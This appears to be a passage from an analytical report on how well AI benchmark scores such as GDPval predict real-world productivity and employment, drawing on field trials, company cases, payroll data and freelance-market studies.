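OpenAI measured growth proportionally, which favours departments that start with a low share of messages going to frontier models. A department that raises this share from 2 to 4 percent has doubled it, while one that goes from 40 to 50 percent has increased it by only a quarter, despite moving more of its messages. Technical departments already used frontier models more, so they had less room for proportional growth.

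OpenAI's figure of 0.34 is almost the same as the correlation of 0.33 between work-sample tests and job performance in section 7, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show that GDPval predicts as well as a hiring test does. The 0.33 comes from many studies and relates people's test scores to how well they did the job, while OpenAI's figure relates improvements in a model to how often people chose it.

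### What usage leaves out

People can use a model more without getting more done. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output per month in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. This doesn't mean that the company's lawyers did 13 times as much legal work, because agents write a lot of text while they search files, run commands and correct themselves, and people may never read most of it.

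Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) covers another OpenAI study, which counted requests for tasks that belong to a different occupation from the user's own. The researchers cautioned that such counts don't measure productivity, the quality of the work or hiring decisions. A clerk's request for a contract clause is counted the same way whether it saves a lawyer an hour or causes the lawyer a problem.

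Usage may also depend less on scores as models improve. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that in October a 10-point rise in a model's intelligence score was associated with 20 percent more traffic from developers, down from nearly 69 percent in late 2025. One possible reason is that cheaper models have become good enough for many tasks. Once a model can reconcile an order list, a better one offers no benefit on that task. A benchmark could then predict very well whether a model is good enough for a task, but correlate only weakly with usage among the models that are good enough.

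### Trials with real workers

Field trials come closer to measuring work done well, because they count results. The best-known trial in office work, *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company, mostly in 2020 and 2021. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies, and agents decided whether to send them.

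Agents using the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, in both speed and quality. The most experienced agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The assistant used a version of GPT from before ChatGPT and would presumably have scored very low on GDPval, where even GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons. It was still useful because it only had to suggest a good sentence to someone who already knew what the customer wanted. So a low score for unaided work is poor evidence that a model can't help workers.

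A randomised trial with 573 consultants gives more direct evidence of this. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of the consultants ChatGPT and training in how to use it, then set the consultants data science tasks outside their own skills. The researchers had chosen three tasks that ChatGPT couldn't solve by itself, so it would have failed a benchmark built from them. Consultants with ChatGPT still scored higher than the others on all three, though not as high as professional data scientists.

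The consultants who had used ChatGPT were no better afterwards at answering technical questions without it. Accounts clerks who relied on AI to get through unfamiliar work might therefore need it just as much a year later.

Neither trial tests whether a higher-scoring model gives better results than a lower-scoring one, because each compares one AI tool with none. A company could test this by randomly assigning clerks to five models with different benchmark scores and counting the errors that reach the accounts. It would learn a lot about those five models but less about the benchmark, because with only five data points, the correlation between scores and errors would have to be stronger than 0.88 to pass the usual test of significance.

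### Companies that replaced staff

Some companies have gone further and replaced customer service staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported a quarter fewer repeat enquiries, which suggests that the assistant was solving customers' problems. In 2025, its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again while keeping the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision in August 2025 and admitted that it still needed the staff.

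These cases are weak evidence about current models, which are much better. They are also a biased sample, because the news covers public reversals but not companies that quietly stop replacing clerks who leave. But they show how easily an early measure can mislead. Klarna's figures covered the assistant's first month, and a count of chats handled can look excellent even when customers with unusual problems aren't getting them solved.

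Larger studies compare many firms, and their results disagree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises several. In the US, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young workers in exposed jobs did worse, but it made no difference whether their employer encouraged AI use. If AI were the cause, we would expect a larger change at firms that encouraged it, unless employees at the other firms were using it anyway.

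### Are there fewer clerks?

The lab's own data come from ADP, a payroll company, and cover 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The researchers sorted more than 730 occupations into five groups by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. They then followed employment to April 2026:

| Age | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
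| --- | --- | --- |
| All ages | +1.1% a year | +2.0% a year |
| 22 to 25 | −3.8% a year | +2.0% a year |

Over the whole period, employment of the youngest workers, aged 22 to 25, fell by about 12 percent in the most exposed jobs and rose by about 7 percent in the least exposed. Customer service is one of the occupations where it fell substantially. The overall difference is small because this age group made up only 7.4 percent of the sample.

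The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also used data on how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where users mostly delegated whole tasks. There was no clear pattern in occupations where users mostly worked on tasks together with the AI. Benchmarks also test the delegation of whole tasks, but the researchers sorted occupations by exposure and usage, not by benchmark scores, so their finding isn't evidence about scores. A similar test of GDPval would compare its win rates for 44 occupations with changes in employment in each.

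Data entry keyers are a small part of these groups, and their numbers were falling long before ChatGPT. Their employment fell by more than half between the early 2000s and 2022, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Companies bought scanners that read text, had customers type their own details into web forms, and sent keying work to countries with lower wages.

That history makes it hard to see an effect of AI. A fall of one half over 20 years is 3.4 percent a year. If keyer jobs had continued to disappear at that rate after November 2022, about 11 percent would have gone by April 2026, almost the same as the 12 percent fall among young workers in the most exposed occupations. It would be wrong to blame AI for that whole decline, even though the timing and size would both fit. The test for an effect of AI is whether the decline sped up.

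Another reason offshoring is hard to separate from AI is that work done entirely on a computer is easy both to automate and to move. Lambert and Schindler found that junior workers' share of hiring fell in jobs exposed to AI, but that exposure to remote work could explain the pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose study the Stanford data extend, still found a decline after allowing for remote work and interest rates. Tucker found that some of the fall in early-career hiring may have begun before ChatGPT. Studies of total employment, including one by the Budget Lab at Yale, find little relationship with AI exposure, and Johnston and Makridis found that more exposed sectors added jobs.

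AI's effects may be easier to see in hiring than in employment. A company that wants fewer clerks can stop replacing those who leave, which is cheaper than dismissing anyone. If a tenth of clerks leave each year and employers replace only half of them, vacancies fall by 50 percent and employment by 5 percent. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Gibson (2026), in *AI and employment*, describes a report of falling vacancies in the occupations most at risk from AI, including posts that require several years' experience. This can be consistent with Stanford's finding that employment has clearly fallen only among young workers, because experienced people who already have jobs mostly keep them.

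### Freelance work

Freelance markets should react sooner, because clients can stop buying without dismissing anyone. One early study covered 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT came out, listings for easily automated work fell by 21 percent relative to listings for manual-intensive work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work on the freelance marketplace Upwork, a description that fits much data entry.

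A longer study, by Siddiq and Zhang at UCLA, found a smaller fall. It followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7 percent. Because one figure is for listings and the other is for hirings, the smaller fall doesn't show that the market recovered.

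Siddiq and Zhang also found, more unusually, that in exposed categories freelancers' education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who gets hired. Their hourly rate became a better predictor, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. Perhaps clients now expect anyone with a chatbot to do acceptable work. But many of the cheapest freelancers on a global platform live in low-wage countries, so to an American keyer this shift looks the same as offshoring.

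OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, describes demand as shifting between kinds of work and found that AI-related postings were for bigger projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures, comparing postings of the same type and month. For AI-related work, fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher and hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, but hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. Clients seem to be buying more work rather than paying much more per hour. These are associations, and they concern people hired for AI-related projects, who are probably not the people losing simple data entry jobs.

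Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* lists data entry among the human-led work that companies still pay for, although Upwork has a reason to stress this because it earns its money from such hiring.

### Why do economic effects lag behind scores?

Benchmark scores have risen far faster than anything in the economic statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the US economy. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence that it was, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two was the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which had been rising for years before ChatGPT was released. Growth in total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital, was no different from recent levels.

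Benchmark designers have offered three explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What you would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Adoption is slow | Heavy users already gain a lot, and others catch up even without better models |
| Tests miss real workflows | Skilled, willing users gain less than the scores suggest |
| Tests favour what is easy to grade and train for | Scores drop on new tasks, and the open-ended parts of a job improve last |

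In the paper that introduced GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues argue that adoption rates and GDP growth lag behind what AI can do, because earlier technologies took years or decades to spread through the economy. A benchmark is supposed to measure AI's abilities before they show up in those figures.

There is good evidence that adoption is uneven. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US workers, found AI in use across many occupations and tasks, but by fewer than half the workers in most of them. Exposure scores explained only part of the variation. Two bookkeepers with nearly identical work could use the same models, so faults in benchmarks can't explain why one uses AI and the other doesn't. Some of the difference must come from the people and their employers.

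Firms also differ widely in how much they use AI. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as much AI output per active user in June as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) calls the gap between people who take advantage of AI and everyone else an "overhang", and reports that typical power users rely on about seven times more of the models' advanced reasoning than typical users. If slow adoption were the main problem, the top tenth of firms should be far more productive by now. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether they are, and the company calls output an imperfect measure of business value. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in wider adoption, since it sells AI products.

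Requests to frontier models more than tripled in seven months among OpenAI's business users, so these companies aren't slow to try new models. Any delay in adoption there is more likely to come from reorganising the work around the models, such as deciding who checks the output and which steps to combine (see section 9).

Sun and colleagues, who built Agents' Last Exam, call the gap "largely an evaluation problem". They argue that the field has lacked tests of long, valuable work in real professional settings. They sorted 16 major benchmarks into the 55 fields their own benchmark uses and found that 13 fields had no coverage. They also point out that GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but less than 50 percent on even the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam. Someone who had seen only the first score would have expected much faster automation.

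Part of that contrast comes from choosing hard tasks, as section 6 explained. Sun and colleagues think that the tests are incomplete, but also that good tests speed up progress (section 6) and that deployment often follows, as they believe happened in computer vision with ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Programming is consistent with this view, since it has the most benchmarks and early, heavy use of agents. But code is also easy to check automatically, and the developers who build the models need the tool themselves, so programming might have adopted agents first even without a famous benchmark.

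Epoch AI puts more weight on how people build and use the tests. Hong and colleagues argue that designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI instead of people, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Scores fell when Mercor added new questions to BrowseComp (section 6), which is consistent with training for the test, although the new questions may have been harder.

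Epoch AI's own results are the clearest evidence that slow adoption doesn't fully explain why economic effects lag behind scores. Its staff study these models for a living and were eager to automate their tasks, yet the best models still didn't meet their standard. Its researchers conclude that the effects lag because 65 percent isn't enough, and they expect the effects to grow as models do more tasks well enough that the output needs no fixing. If so, scores can rise for years with little visible effect before a small further rise matters a great deal. This probably overstates the importance of that threshold, because a draft that needs correcting can still save time, as the call-centre agents found with suggested replies.

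There are other reasons why employment might not change much as scores rise. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that AI can do many of an occupation's tasks without ending the occupation, because customers want to deal with a person or an institution needs someone to be accountable. Lower costs can also increase demand for the work. If processing an insurance claim became 30 percent cheaper and customers made more small claims as a result, the insurer might keep all its clerks. Employment would then stay the same even though productivity had risen as a benchmark predicted.

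For data entry, the third explanation is probably the weakest, because it is easy to check whether a record is correct, both in a test and in an office. The second explanation still applies where only a colleague knows about the rule or the missing purchase order. If agents become reliable on messy simulated records and offices with similar records still don't use them, slow adoption will be the most likely reason.
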